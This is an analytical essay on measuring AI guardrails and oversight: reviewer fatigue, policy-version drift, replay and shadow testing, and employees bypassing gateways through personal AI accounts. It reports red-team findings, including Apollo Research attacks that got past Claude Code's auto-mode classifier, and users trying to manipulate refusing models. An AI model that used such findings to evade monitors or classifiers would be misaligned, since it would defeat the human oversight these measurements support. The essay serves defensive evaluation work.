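Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. The decline may partly reflect differences between testers who get through 50 prompts and those who don't.

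There are other reasons not to apply the 13.6% to a review team. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so a mistake did them no harm. They were approving an agent's actions while doing another task, whereas a dedicated reviewer only reviews. The study covered only dangerous commands, so it doesn't compare how often the testers and the classifier stop harmless ones. Anthropic makes the classifier and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. I expect trained reviewers to do much better than 13.6%, but the finding that people stop reading after many harmless prompts probably holds generally.

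 In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it puts to them, which suggests that they look harder at a few large decisions than at many small ones. (Some users switch the prompts off altogether, as a later section describes.)

Reviewers catch a larger share of violations when violations are common and the list is short. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately let through about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 86% in Anthropic's study. An automated reviewer in Yan's experiment let through about 46%, so classifiers don't always do much better than people.

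Psychologists call part of this difference the prevalence effect: people miss more targets when targets are rare. Earlier researchers found it in radiology and airport baggage screening. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the images showed such cells, the students missed 51.1% of them. Taking the majority vote of seven students made the result worse, because when each person is more likely to be wrong than right, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

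About 14% of the chat's flags are violations, close to that 10%. If reviewers missed half of these violations, measured precision would be 6.9%, and more labels or second opinions wouldn't correct it. Recall estimates are at greater risk because only one in 5,000 allowed requests is a violation. If reviewers confirmed all 720 flagged violations but overlooked half of the 180 that the guardrail missed, measured recall would be 89% instead of the true 80%.

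Research on human vigilance finds that detection gets worse as signals become rarer and monitoring goes on longer, according to a summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a paper on language models. A recent failure can restore attention, but apparently only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervising an AI agent fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the paper calls the evidence suggestive.

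Sending more cases to review can let more harm through if the reviewer tires. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 cases and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a floor of 20%. When this reviewer saw all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when only the riskiest 64% of actions went to review. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and didn't measure it, so the result shows that the effect is possible but not how many flags a day are too many.

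A team can measure its own reviewers by mixing in cases with known answers. Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Participants got feedback on a set of known images, in which the share showing cancerous cells was either 20% or 50%. Those who saw the 50% set missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. Asking for a probability instead of yes or no also reduced misses in the combined labels. At the 20% share, the best method adjusted those probabilities, using the known images to correct for the crowd's tendency to guess too low. Its miss rate was about 9%, compared with 28% for plain majority labels, and its false alarm rate was about 3%.

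On the invented gateway, each of the 13 reviewers could get 30 known cases a week, half of them violating, with the correct answer shown after each one. Four weeks would give 780 decisions on known violations, enough to estimate the team's miss rate to within about 4 percentage points and to compare the start of a shift with the end. The known cases would use 390 of the team's 494 spare reviews each week, so the gateway would need a fourteenth reviewer.

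## Comparing figures across policy versions

Even accurate reviewers label requests according to a written policy, and policies change. Suppose the shop adds a rule against using its support chat to write fake product reviews. Each week, 600 requests that used to count as harmless are now violations. The detector hasn't changed, but it was already flagging 120 of these requests, and those flags now count as correct.

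| Support chat, one week | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Violating requests | 900 | 1,500 |
| Flags | 5,216 | 5,216 |
| Correct flags | 720 | 840 |
| Recall | 80% | 56% |
| Precision | 13.8% | 16.1% |

Recall falls by 24 points and precision rises by more than 2, although the detector flags exactly the same requests as before.

### Four changes that look alike on a chart

These figures can change when the written policy, the detector or its threshold, the guarded model (the one that answers users), or the traffic changes. A team can tell these causes apart by asking what happens to one fixed request.

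| What changed | Verdict on the same request | Correct label for the same request |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | same | may change |
| Detector or threshold | may change | same |
| Guarded model | may change, because the answer is different | same |
| Traffic | same | same |

If neither the verdicts nor the labels change on old requests, the cause is new traffic, such as the shifts between routes described earlier.

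The guarded model is the easiest of the four to overlook. Suppose 100 of the chat's 720 correct flags come from the output check, which reads the model's answer. The shop then switches to a model that refuses half of those 100 requests on its own. The output check has nothing to flag in a refusal. Correct flags therefore fall to 670 and measured recall falls to 74%, even though fewer users now get forbidden answers.

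Sometimes the detector and the guarded model can't change separately. The first stage of Cunningham and colleagues' classifier system uses the guarded model's internal activations, so a new model needs a new first stage.

### Policy-version drift

Policy-version drift occurs when different policy versions decide requests on different routes at the same time, or on the same route at different times. A figure pooled across versions therefore doesn't describe any single guardrail.

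To track drift across routes, the team should measure the share of requests decided by the current version and the time a new version takes to reach every route. Suppose a new detector version reaches the support chat 5 days after release and the coding assistant after 12. In the second week, the new version decides 92.9% of the gateway's requests but only 51% of the violating ones, because most violations are on the coding assistant. The share is therefore worth calculating for each route as well as for the whole gateway.

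To track drift over time, the team should report how many policy versions ran on a route in each period and how many requests each version decided. If the fake-review rule takes effect after three days of a week, the chat's recall for that week is 63%, although it was not 63% on any single day. The team should report the days before and after the change separately.

Both measures depend on the policy version logged with each verdict. That version should also cover any prompt given to the detector, and the log should name the guarded model. At the monitoring company Datadog, each update to a rule, classifier or prompt creates a new version, according to *Evaluating our AI Guard application to improve quality and control cost* by Mola, Guo and Potts. Cisco goes further and never edits a released version. It adds each new version alongside the old ones, so several can run at once and customers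 can return to an earlier one, according to *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* by Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025).

The policy version stamp has to come from the server that made the decision, because the version in the settings may not be the one running. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan et al., 2026) describes PayPal's gateway, whose policies control which models employees may use and how much they may spend. Its servers regularly check for a new set of policies, and a server that fails to load one keeps the last good set. This prevents a faulty file from stopping the service, but one server can stay on an old version while the rest update. PayPal therefore shows administrators the saved and enforced versions separately.

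Reviewers' labels should also record the policy version used. Flags from before a policy change may still be in the queue when the new version takes effect. If reviewers judge last week's chat flags by the new rule, last week's precision becomes 16.1% instead of 13.8%. Reviewers should apply the policy that was in force when the request arrived if they are measuring the old version, and the current policy if they are deciding whether to lift a block.

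### Replaying stored requests

Replay runs the same stored requests through two versions of a detector, so traffic can't explain any difference:

1. Take all the requests from one period, including those the gateway allowed.
2. Run the old and new versions on each request.
3. Set aside the requests on which the versions disagree.
4. Have reviewers label those requests under one policy, without knowing which version flagged them.
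5. Count the correct and mistaken flags that the new version adds and removes.

Here is a replay of one week of the support chat under the old policy. The last two columns show the true numbers, which the team knows only for the requests it labels.

| | Requests | Violating | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions flag | 4,100 | 680 | 3,420 |
| Only the old version flags | 1,116 | 40 | 1,076 |
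| Only the new version flags | 700 | 130 | 570 |
| Neither flags | 894,084 | 50 | 894,034 |

The new version adds 130 correct flags and loses 40, for a net gain of 90. It also makes 506 fewer mistaken flags. Measuring these differences takes 1,816 labels. Reviewers have already produced 1,116 of them, because the old version flagged those requests when they arrived. Labeling the other 700 takes about six hours at half a minute each.

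Labelling only the disagreements gives the difference between the versions but not the recall of either. If the team assumes that the two versions together found every violation, it estimates the new version's recall at 810 out of 850, or 95%. The true figure is 90%, because neither version flags another 50 violations and nobody labels them. This is the verification bias described earlier. Pal and colleagues guard against this kind of error when they compare Uber's guardrail with a stronger judge model, by having people rule on the disagreements and on a sample of the cases where the two agree. On the support chat, a small sample of that kind would rarely include one of the 50, so estimating recall still takes the sampling methods described earlier.

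Gains and losses should be reported separately, because a good overall result can hide new failures. For example, Apollo Research gave Anthropic attacks that had got past Claude Code's auto-mode classifier, and Anthropic hardened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

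The drop in the miss rate from 12% to 7% covers shared and unseen attacks together. At a starting miss rate of 12%, out of every 1,000 attacks, the hardened classifier catches about 60 that the previous version missed and misses about 18 that it caught. That trade is worth making, but someone should read the 18, because an attacker could exploit any pattern they share. The 7% may slightly understate the miss rate on new attacks, because it includes attacks that Anthropic used to improve the classifier. The announcement doesn't say whether the hardened version blocks more harmless commands.

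Running every past version on the same data shows how much of a trend comes from the measuring tool. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, did this with a rule-based classifier that looks for coding-agent work that ended with no check after the last edit. They ran four versions on the same 893 episodes from one developer's sessions. After each audit, they rewrote rules that had misjudged episodes. For example, the first version didn't recognise some quick import tests as checks.

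| Classifier version | Episodes labelled unchecked | Precision in an audit of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.1% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 27.4% | no audit reported |
| 3 | 27.4% | 73.3% |
| 4 | 25.1% | 83.3% |

If each version had run in a different month, the chart would have shown developers becoming much more careful. In fact the episodes never changed, so the whole fall comes from the rules. The rise in precision is less certain, because 20 correct out of 30 and 25 out of 30 could easily differ by chance. The authors also audited 30 episodes that version 4 had labelled as checked and found one mistake. They used both audits to correct the final rate:

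0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 = 23.4%

The first product is the share the classifier correctly labelled unchecked, and the second is the share it missed. The 95% interval is 17.1% to 35.7%, much wider than the gap between versions 2 and 4. The rules were also tuned on this developer's sessions, so the classifier may do worse on other developers' sessions.

Replay can't show how users would have reacted. A customer whom the new version would have blocked might have rephrased, complained or left, but the stored conversation continues. Where the old version blocked any of the 1,116 requests that only it flagged, and did so at the input, the model never answered, so the new output check has no output to evaluate unless the team generates answers now. Replay also runs without live load, so it can't reveal timeouts.

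### Relabelling a reference set

A reference set is a fixed collection of requests with human labels. Every new detector version runs on it, and the team relabels it whenever the policy changes. The team should keep the old labels alongside the new ones so that it can separate the effects of policy changes from those of detector changes.

Suppose the shop introduces a new detector after its fake-review rule. For simplicity, the reference set is one fully labelled week of chat, and the detector flags 1,230 of the 1,500 violations in that week.

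| Labels | Detector | Correct flags | All flags | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | Old | 720 | 5,216 | 80% | 13.8% |
| New policy | Old | 840 | 5,216 | 56% | 16.1% |
| New policy | New | 1,230 | 5,730 | 82% | 21.5% |

The middle row shows that the policy change lowered recall by 24 points and the new detector raised it by 26. A chart with only the first and last rows would show only the net rise of 2 points.

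Reviewers often don't need to relabel everything after a policy change. *SingGuard* (2026) introduces a guard model that reads the operator's current rules, and describes training data in which the same sample gets a new label after each edit to the policy. An edit that widens a rule can make a safe sample unsafe, and an exemption can do the reverse. So if the new policy only adds prohibitions, reviewers need to recheck only the items previously labelled safe, and if it only adds exemptions, only those labelled unsafe. A rewritten policy usually does both, so reviewers have to recheck everything.

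A reference set also becomes less useful as developers learn to pass it. Pal and colleagues use three sets, one of clear-cut cases, one of attacks and one sampled from live traffic, and a new policy has to meet the thresholds on all three. They keep the examples that prompted a change out of the set that tests it, and they keep near-duplicates and variants of one attack on the same side of that split. Even a well-kept set covers only the kinds of request already collected, so it should get new items regularly. The team can then compare versions on the items that every version has been tested on.

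### Shadow mode on current traffic

Shadow mode can compare a new version with the active one on today's requests. The team labels the disagreements as it would in a replay. Unlike a replay, shadow mode exposes the new version to live load and delays, and it doesn't require an archive of old prompts.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a study of software updates for embodied agents such as robots, reports that isolated tests found an average of 24 cases per run in which an update drifted from policy, and that shadow mode found 17 more. The isolated tests missed every case of unstable retries, which appeared only under live timing. This was a case study of robots' actions, so the proportions may not carry over to a chat gateway, but timeouts and retries are a problem there too.

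Shadow mode is particularly good at revealing harmless traffic that nobody thought to test. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a checker that looks for fabricated content in an AI agent's output. On the first live run, its rule against repeated boilerplate wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten content sources legitimately shared. The error would have recurred every day, but the developers fixed it the same day, and the checker then raised no alarms for 26 days. By the rule of three, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as one day in nine. Those 26 days also don't measure recall, because the checker may have had nothing to catch.

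A much larger example is the month-long shadow trial of Constitutional Classifiers++, in which Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% refusal rate discussed earlier. The rate under enforcement could be lower, because in shadow mode a conversation that the classifier would have stopped continues, and its later messages can add flags. It could also be higher, because some users would rephrase after a real block and trigger more blocks.

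The paper also compares four generations of the system by their refusal rates in the first week each ran on production traffic. Those weeks fell at different times, and the systems guarded different Claude models. The newest system's rate is slightly higher than the previous system's 0.036%, but the cause could be the classifier, the guarded model or the users. Running the older system in shadow mode on the same traffic would have separated these causes, although any classifier tied to one model's internals would first need retraining. First-week figures may also miss attackers who arrive later.

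### Staged release with a comparison group

To learn how users react, the team has to enforce the new version on some of them. In a staged release, the gateway assigns a small random share of users to the new version and keeps the rest on the old one. It should assign versions by user rather than by request, because otherwise someone blocked by one version could resend the message and reach the other. Both groups send requests in the same week, so a sale or an attack campaign affects both and doesn't distort the comparison.

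A staged release to a small group can reveal a surge in denials but not a loss of recall. If 5% of the support chat's users get the new version, they send about 45,000 requests a week, and about 261 of those would be denied at the old rate. Chance moves that count by about 32 either way, so a rise of a quarter would stand out within a week. But the group sends only about 45 violations a week. Even if the team found every miss, the 95% interval around a recall of 80% would be about 12 points either way. The team should therefore measure recall first, by replay or in shadow mode, and use the staged release to measure denials, complaints and abandoned chats. It should write down in advance what result would stop the release.

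Companies often choose the early group for convenience. Sasidharan and colleagues describe PayPal pilots that enrol named groups of employees and let an administrator set enforcement to off, shadow or full. This limits the damage from a bad policy, but volunteers or a single department may behave differently from everyone else. Cisco moves customers to a new version gradually, which creates the same problem if the first customers aren't a random sample. Even with random assignment, a determined attacker can open several accounts and use whichever is on the weaker version.

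### When the vendor changes the detector

All these methods assume that the operator knows a change is coming. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when the operator does not. Perspective is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that scores text for toxicity. Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users version numbers to pin or a list of changes. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts in 2023, about 10,000 had moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 had moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. An operator with a fixed threshold would have seen flags fall sharply and might have concluded that users were writing less toxic text.

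Perspective closes at the end of 2026, after which nobody can rerun any version of it. Operators replacing it should run the new detector alongside it before then, or they will be unable to connect the old figures to the new ones.

Sending a fixed set of texts to the vendor's service at regular intervals can detect changes in the service. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, did this with 3,121 Wikipedia pages. They asked language models to repeat each page every two weeks and sent the pages to OpenAI's moderation service weekly. The moderation service stayed constant between public updates, but GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot changed without announcement. In early September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate on pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20%, a difference of two pages.

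With so few pages, random variation in the model's replies matters. When the researchers sent GPT-4.1 a page on anti-abortion movements that it had not refused before, it refused 75 times out of 100. At that rate, two single tests will disagree 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25) even when nothing has changed. An operator should therefore send each text several times in each round, and should also include texts that score near its threshold, where a small change in the model will first alter verdicts. A fixed set of texts can show that something changed and roughly when, but not why, and it will miss changes that affect only other kinds of text.

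### Keeping prompts for replay

A replay needs stored text, but privacy rules generally require companies to keep as little of it as possible for as short a time as possible. Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 of 102,233 raw records, spread over 16 of 45 coding sessions. Only 44 of those records were human prompts, so deleting users' prompts would have removed about 3% of them. The rest were the agent's own messages and the commands it passed to tools. Their compact log, which leaves out all content, contained no such strings, but it can't be used to test a new text detector.

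Masking the sensitive parts only partly solves the problem, because a detector that looks for card numbers can't be tested on text where they have been masked. Keeping the detector's scores without the text lets a team test a new threshold on past traffic, but not a new detector or policy.

Cisco stores customers' prompts only with the customer's permission. When those prompts aren't available, Swanda and colleagues examine changes in the flag rate on synthetic or previously captured prompts. The customers who refuse are plausibly those with the most sensitive text, such as hospitals and banks, so testing before release is least likely to reveal a new version's errors on that kind of text.

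Shadow mode reduces the text a team needs to keep. The gateway can run both versions on each request as it arrives, then keep only the requests on which they disagree. In the replay above, that would be 1,816 of the chat's 900,000 weekly requests, or 0.2%. Reviewers could label them within days, and the gateway would then delete the text and keep the labels. The team would still need a small random sample of the other requests to look for violations that both versions miss.

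The deletion date for the text should depend on how long a release takes. Cisco's process for new models takes several days to weeks, so a gateway that deletes everything after seven days might no longer have the text when someone asks why a verdict changed. I would keep the random sample for about a month, with access limited to reviewers, and build the permanent reference set from synthetic requests and requests from users who have agreed. If a user later withdraws, the team should delete their items and recalculate the older versions' scores on the rest.

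## What users do after a denial

After a denial, a user may reword the request, resend it unchanged, give up, try another route through the gateway, or bypass the gateway by using a personal account or connecting directly to a model provider. The gateway's log records only some of these actions.

| Response | What the gateway's log contains | What else a team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording an honest request | a similar request from the same person soon afterwards | a reviewer's label, because a disguised violation looks much the same |
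| Retrying | the same text again | nothing |
| Moving to another route | a similar request elsewhere in the gateway | a user identifier that both routes share |
| Giving up | no further requests | a survey or interview |
| Leaving the gateway | few or no further requests | network logs, provider bills, expense claims or surveys |

A user who gives up after a denial can look the same in the gateway log as one who continues outside the gateway. Network logs from company devices help distinguish the two because they list connections to AI services that bypass the gateway. If someone uses the company's account with a provider but skips the gateway, the provider will bill for more requests than the gateway forwarded. Expense claims show paid subscriptions but not free accounts.

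The shop has no such data about its customers. Someone who abandons the support chat may phone instead or buy elsewhere, and the shop can find out only by asking. It can, however, count the people wrongly denied as well as the requests. If every wrongly denied customer is denied twice, the chat's 4,496 wrongful denials a week affect 2,248 people.

### A measure of bypass

A user bypasses a guardrail by moving to a path it doesn't cover. A team can measure bypass among employees by taking the share of denied users who appear on an uncovered path within a set time and subtracting the share for similar users who had no denial.

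Suppose 400 users of the invented coding assistant get at least one denial in a week, and network logs show 60 of them using a personal AI account within seven days. The team pairs each of the 400 with a colleague who had no denial, does similar work, sends about as many requests and used outside AI services about as often the month before. Twenty of these colleagues use a personal account in the same seven days. Bypass is therefore 15% − 5%, or 10 percentage points (95% interval about 6 to 14), which means the denials sent roughly 40 people outside the gateway.

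The raw 15% is too high because some employees use a personal account anyway for unrelated reasons, such as planning a holiday. The choice of colleagues for comparison also matters, because people who use AI all day get more denials and are more likely to have their own account. If the team had compared the 400 with randomly chosen colleagues, most of whom rarely use AI, it might have found only 4 on personal accounts and reported a bypass of 14 points.

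The measure is still probably too low, since company logs don't cover private phones. If the logs record half of the outside use in both groups, measured bypass is 5 points. It will be lower still if denied users switch to their phones because they know the company can see what they do on their laptops.

Pairing can't remove every difference. For example, an employee with an urgent deadline may be more likely both to paste forbidden material and to have a personal account. A staged release solves this by assigning versions at random, so the team can compare outside use among everyone on the stricter version with outside use among everyone on the other. The team can also compare users whose requests scored just above the threshold with those who scored just below it, since the two groups differ little apart from the denial.

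### Why the gateway looks safer

Suppose the 40 employees take all their AI work with them, which is 4,000 requests a week, including 300 violating ones.

| Coding assistant, one week | Before | After 40 people leave |
|---|---|---|
| Requests through the gateway | 100,000 | 96,000 |
| Denials | 2,090 | 1,832 |
| Violations the gateway misses | 400 | 340 |
| Recall on requests through the gateway | 80% | 80% |
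| Violations outside the gateway | 0 | 300 |
| All violations that the guardrail didn't stop | 400 | 640 |
| Recall on all requests | 80% | 68% |

The number of violations that the guardrail didn't stop has risen by 60%, but a manager who sees only the first four rows will conclude that staff are behaving better. The provider's own safety checks may catch a few of the 300, but they enforce the provider's policy, which doesn't cover pasting the shop's customer records. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, likewise warns that consumer tools and personal accounts leave an organisation less able to see and audit what its staff do. A fall in traffic after a policy becomes stricter is therefore a reason to measure bypass before anyone reports an improvement.

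### Refusals as a natural experiment

*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) measures what people do when a model itself refuses them. It uses about 354,000 real conversations, held with 15 language models between 2023 and 2025, from the public collections LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat.

Comparing refused users directly with other users can overstate the effect of a refusal, because models refuse riskier prompts more often and people who send such prompts tend to stop sooner whatever the reply. With Koala-13B, the share of users who sent another message was 21 percentage points lower after a refusal than after an answer. After Kireyev adjusted for differences between prompts, the gap was 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

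The method relies on chance. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. One request for a story based on the film *Encanto* appears ten times in the GPT-4 Turbo conversations, and the model refused it nine times and answered it once. Kireyev extends this idea to whole logs:

1. A language model labels the first reply in each conversation as a refusal or an answer, and the log shows whether the user then sent another message.
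2. The analysis keeps only prompts that a moderation tool scored as at least slightly risky, because most refusals occur there.
3. One statistical model estimates from the prompt how likely a refusal was. Another estimates how likely the user was to continue after an answer.
4. For each refused conversation, Kireyev compares what the user did with that second estimate. In one of the refused *Encanto* conversations, the user had an estimated 29% chance of continuing after an answer, and left.
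5. The answered conversations correct errors in the estimates, and those most like the refused ones count most.

The average result is the effect of a refusal on the people who received one. Four of the models appear in two traffic samples, which makes 19 cases, and 13 of these had enough data for a precise estimate. The table shows seven of the 13.

| Model and traffic | Change in share who continue | 95% interval |
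|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023), risky prompts | −17.4 points | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023), risky prompts | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024), risky prompts | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| GPT-4o, risky prompts | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, risky prompts | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, risky prompts | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

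In 7 of the 13 cases, refusals reduced the share of users who continued by about 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, the effect could be zero. GPT-4o has two quite different results on the same service, so the effect of a refusal depends on the users as well as the model. An operator therefore can't use this table to predict the effect on its own users.

Kireyev traced the positive estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to persistent users. With that model, 78% of non-empty messages sent after a refusal repeated the refused request or pressed harder for it. When Kireyev compared refused conversations only with other people's conversations, the estimate fell to +1.9 points, with an interval that includes zero.

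Retrying was common in all 13 cases. Overall, 58% of the non-empty messages after a refusal retried or reworded the request, and another 20% tried to manipulate the model into complying, compared with 6.5% after an answer. Users who send another message are therefore often still trying to get the first request answered, so the loss of satisfied users is probably larger than the table suggests. The 58% includes both people who found better words for an innocent request and people who wanted something forbidden, and separating them requires human labels.

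The method can't rule out every hidden difference between refused and answered conversations, but in six of the 13 cases such a difference could overturn the result only if it more than tripled the odds of a refusal. Both services attracted enthusiasts and testers, and Kireyev warns against applying the effect sizes to consumer products. The analysis covers only English prompts, and because it stops at the user's next message, it can't show where people went. Kireyev also cites an earlier study of a banking chatbot, in which about 45% of long-term departures came after a single failure to make progress and 90% after three or fewer. A shop's customers are probably more like those bank customers than like people testing a free model.

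A gateway denial also differs from a model's refusal because a gateway usually sends a fixed message, while a model can answer part of a request or suggest something else. The method also needs chance variation, and a detector that always gives the same verdict on the same text doesn't provide it. In Kireyev's study, Llama 2 13B refused 68% of its risky prompts so predictably that the estimate was too imprecise to use. If a gateway blocks requests when a check fails, the team could use the resulting false denials instead, because timeouts affect harmless requests almost at random after adjusting for length and time of day. Labelling is cheap, at about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations.

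### Approval prompts that people switched off

Claude Code's approval prompts show how people treat a control that interrupts them often, although the prompts ask for permission rather than deny requests. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 62% of users had either run the tool with its permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" on shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 points every five weeks. Anthropic considers 43% of users to have rules practically equivalent to allowing any command, and another 5% allowed any command outright.

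The 62% includes people who clicked the button once, so the one-quarter share of sessions is a better guide to how much work goes ahead without prompts. We can't predict from either figure how many people will leave a gateway, because Claude Code offers these settings, while moving company work to a personal account may break a rule. Some people may also switch the prompts off only in test environments where little can go wrong.

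### How common unapproved AI use is

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent survey, covering more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries. Researchers at the University of Melbourne worked with the consultancy KPMG and used representative panels in late 2024 and early 2025. Of the employees who used AI at work, 70% used free public tools, 42% used tools from their employer and 18% paid for a public tool. About half had put company information or copyrighted material into a public tool, and 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether their employer allowed it.

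Such uploads were most common where employers had banned generative AI. Among AI users who reported a ban, 67% had uploaded this kind of material, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that outright bans may be ineffective. Bans evidently don't stop everyone, but the survey can't establish that they are ineffective, because its percentages cover only people who use AI at work and so leave out those who obey a ban. For example, if 20 people in a company of 100 use AI despite a ban, and 13 of them upload something, the rate is about twice that of a similar company without a policy where 60 people use AI and 20 upload something. Yet the company with the ban has fewer uploaders. Companies may also ban AI because of uploads that have already happened. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), Samsung did so in 2023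 after finding that employees had put sensitive source code into a public chatbot.

The research organisation Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,021 American adults in March 2026 for *AI is a common workplace tool* (Epoch AI, 2026). Of the 373 who had used AI for work in the past week, 50% used only a personal subscription or free access, 33% used only a service from their employer, and 11% used both (Ipsos, 2026). Many employers have no rule against personal access, so the share of people breaking a rule must be smaller than the share using it.

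Employers seem to see less of the AI use that the company hasn't arranged than their staff do. *Employees Use AI*, from the German economic research institute ZEW, reports a representative 2024 survey of about 9,800 employees. More than 60% used AI at work, and employers had not introduced most of the applications. In 2025, the German digital industry association Bitkom asked 604 companies whether staff used private AI tools at work. According to Euro Security's *Shadow AI increasingly popular among employees* (2025), 8% called the practice widespread, 17% knew of isolated cases and 29% were certain that nobody did it. The survey questions differed, so the gap between the results doesn't measure hidden use. But Germany's Institute for Employment Research (IAB, 2026) treats its own survey of employers as closer to a lower bound, because staff can use AI without the company's knowledge.

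None of these surveys shows that a denial caused anyone to use an outside tool. They measure something closer to the invented comparison group's rate of 20 in 400 than to the 10 points of bypass, and they suggest that the real rate for such a group is well above 5% in many companies.

### Why well-meaning people work around controls

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. People weighed the drawbacks and benefits to themselves and complied up to a point, then complied less. A wrongful denial uses up some of the same goodwill as an awkward password rule, so a guardrail with low precision may also make people less careful about other rules.

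Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *"Comply or Die" Is Dead*, analysed the reasons 126 employees gave for not complying, and identified a perceived conflict between security and getting work done. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) drew on 118 interviews at a multinational company and described employees who care about security but believe they can't follow the official rule. They make up a practice of their own that is safer than ignoring the rule, usually without management's knowledge. The AI equivalent might be an employee who removes customers' names from a document before giving it to a personal chatbot. The bypass measure counts that person the same as someone who pastes in the whole customer list, so it doesn't measure how much harm the bypass did.

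Interviews reveal motives but not how common each one is. A recent set of interviews shows that one rule can be much harder on some people than on others. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), blind and low-vision software professionals described working under a total ban on generative AI. Some used it anyway on a personal laptop. One described the choice as using it "behind the scenes" or risking "lower productivity and being slower". Another explained that during a meeting it takes too many key presses to find a message just sent in the chat.

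### Reasons, appeals and approved alternatives

This research implies that fewer users will bypass a company's gateway if the company makes it easier to keep using, but there is little direct evidence that this holds for AI guardrails.

Giving a reason is the easiest change to make. In Kireyev's data for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals reduced continuation by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6. Longer refusals may explain more, but they may also include part of an answer, so the difference doesn't prove that explanations work. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article published by Anthropic, quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who said that a block "made sense and explained why", but this is one customer's comment, chosen by the vendor. Still, more than half of the AI users in the Melbourne survey had been unsure at some point whether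 they were allowed to use a tool, and a denial message can settle that question. The message should name the rule and a permitted way to do the task, but not the words that triggered the detector, which would help someone trying to get past it.

An appeal lets a wrongly denied user get the decision reversed. Reviewers on the invented gateway already read every flag, so an appeal only has to move a flag to the front of the queue. The average wait is a few minutes on a quiet weekday, but an employee denied on Friday evening waits until Monday and may have switched to a personal account by then. Reviewers also make mistakes, so a repeated appeal should go to a different person. Claude Code instead goes back to asking the user to approve actions by hand after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This keeps people in the tool but makes the user the final check,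 and users approved most dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. This fallback suits rules that mainly protect the user.

An approved alternative seems to help, but some people still use outside services. In the American survey, 44% of people who used AI for work had a service from their employer, and a quarter of those also used a personal one. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, whose colleagues hated approval prompts but whose employer considered skipping them too dangerous. The engineer began building a checker that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person, then dropped it when Anthropic released auto mode. The Gusto engineer who said the block made sense also preferred auto mode to running without checks. People with a fast, checked option may be less tempted to go without checks, but these accounts also come from the vendor's customers.

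A team can test this on its own users by giving a random half of those denied the usual fixed message and the other half a reason, an appeal button and a link to an approved tool, then comparing how many in each half go outside the gateway. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that share from 15% to 10%, it needs about 680 people in each half. At 400 denied users a week, that takes more than three weeks, and longer if some people are denied more than once.

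### The privacy cost of tracking staff

To calculate bypass, someone has to match the people who got denials with the people who visited outside services, and employees may reasonably object. In the Melbourne survey, 42% of employees at organisations using AI said it had increased monitoring and surveillance. Gillespie and colleagues warn that such controls can lower trust if staff take them as a sign of distrust. Kirlappos and Sasse argue that treating mostly trustworthy employees as untrustworthy raises the cost of enforcement, encourages non-compliance and makes violations harder to detect. If managers punish the 60 people in the example, their colleagues will use private phones next time, and measured bypass will fall even as actual bypass grows.

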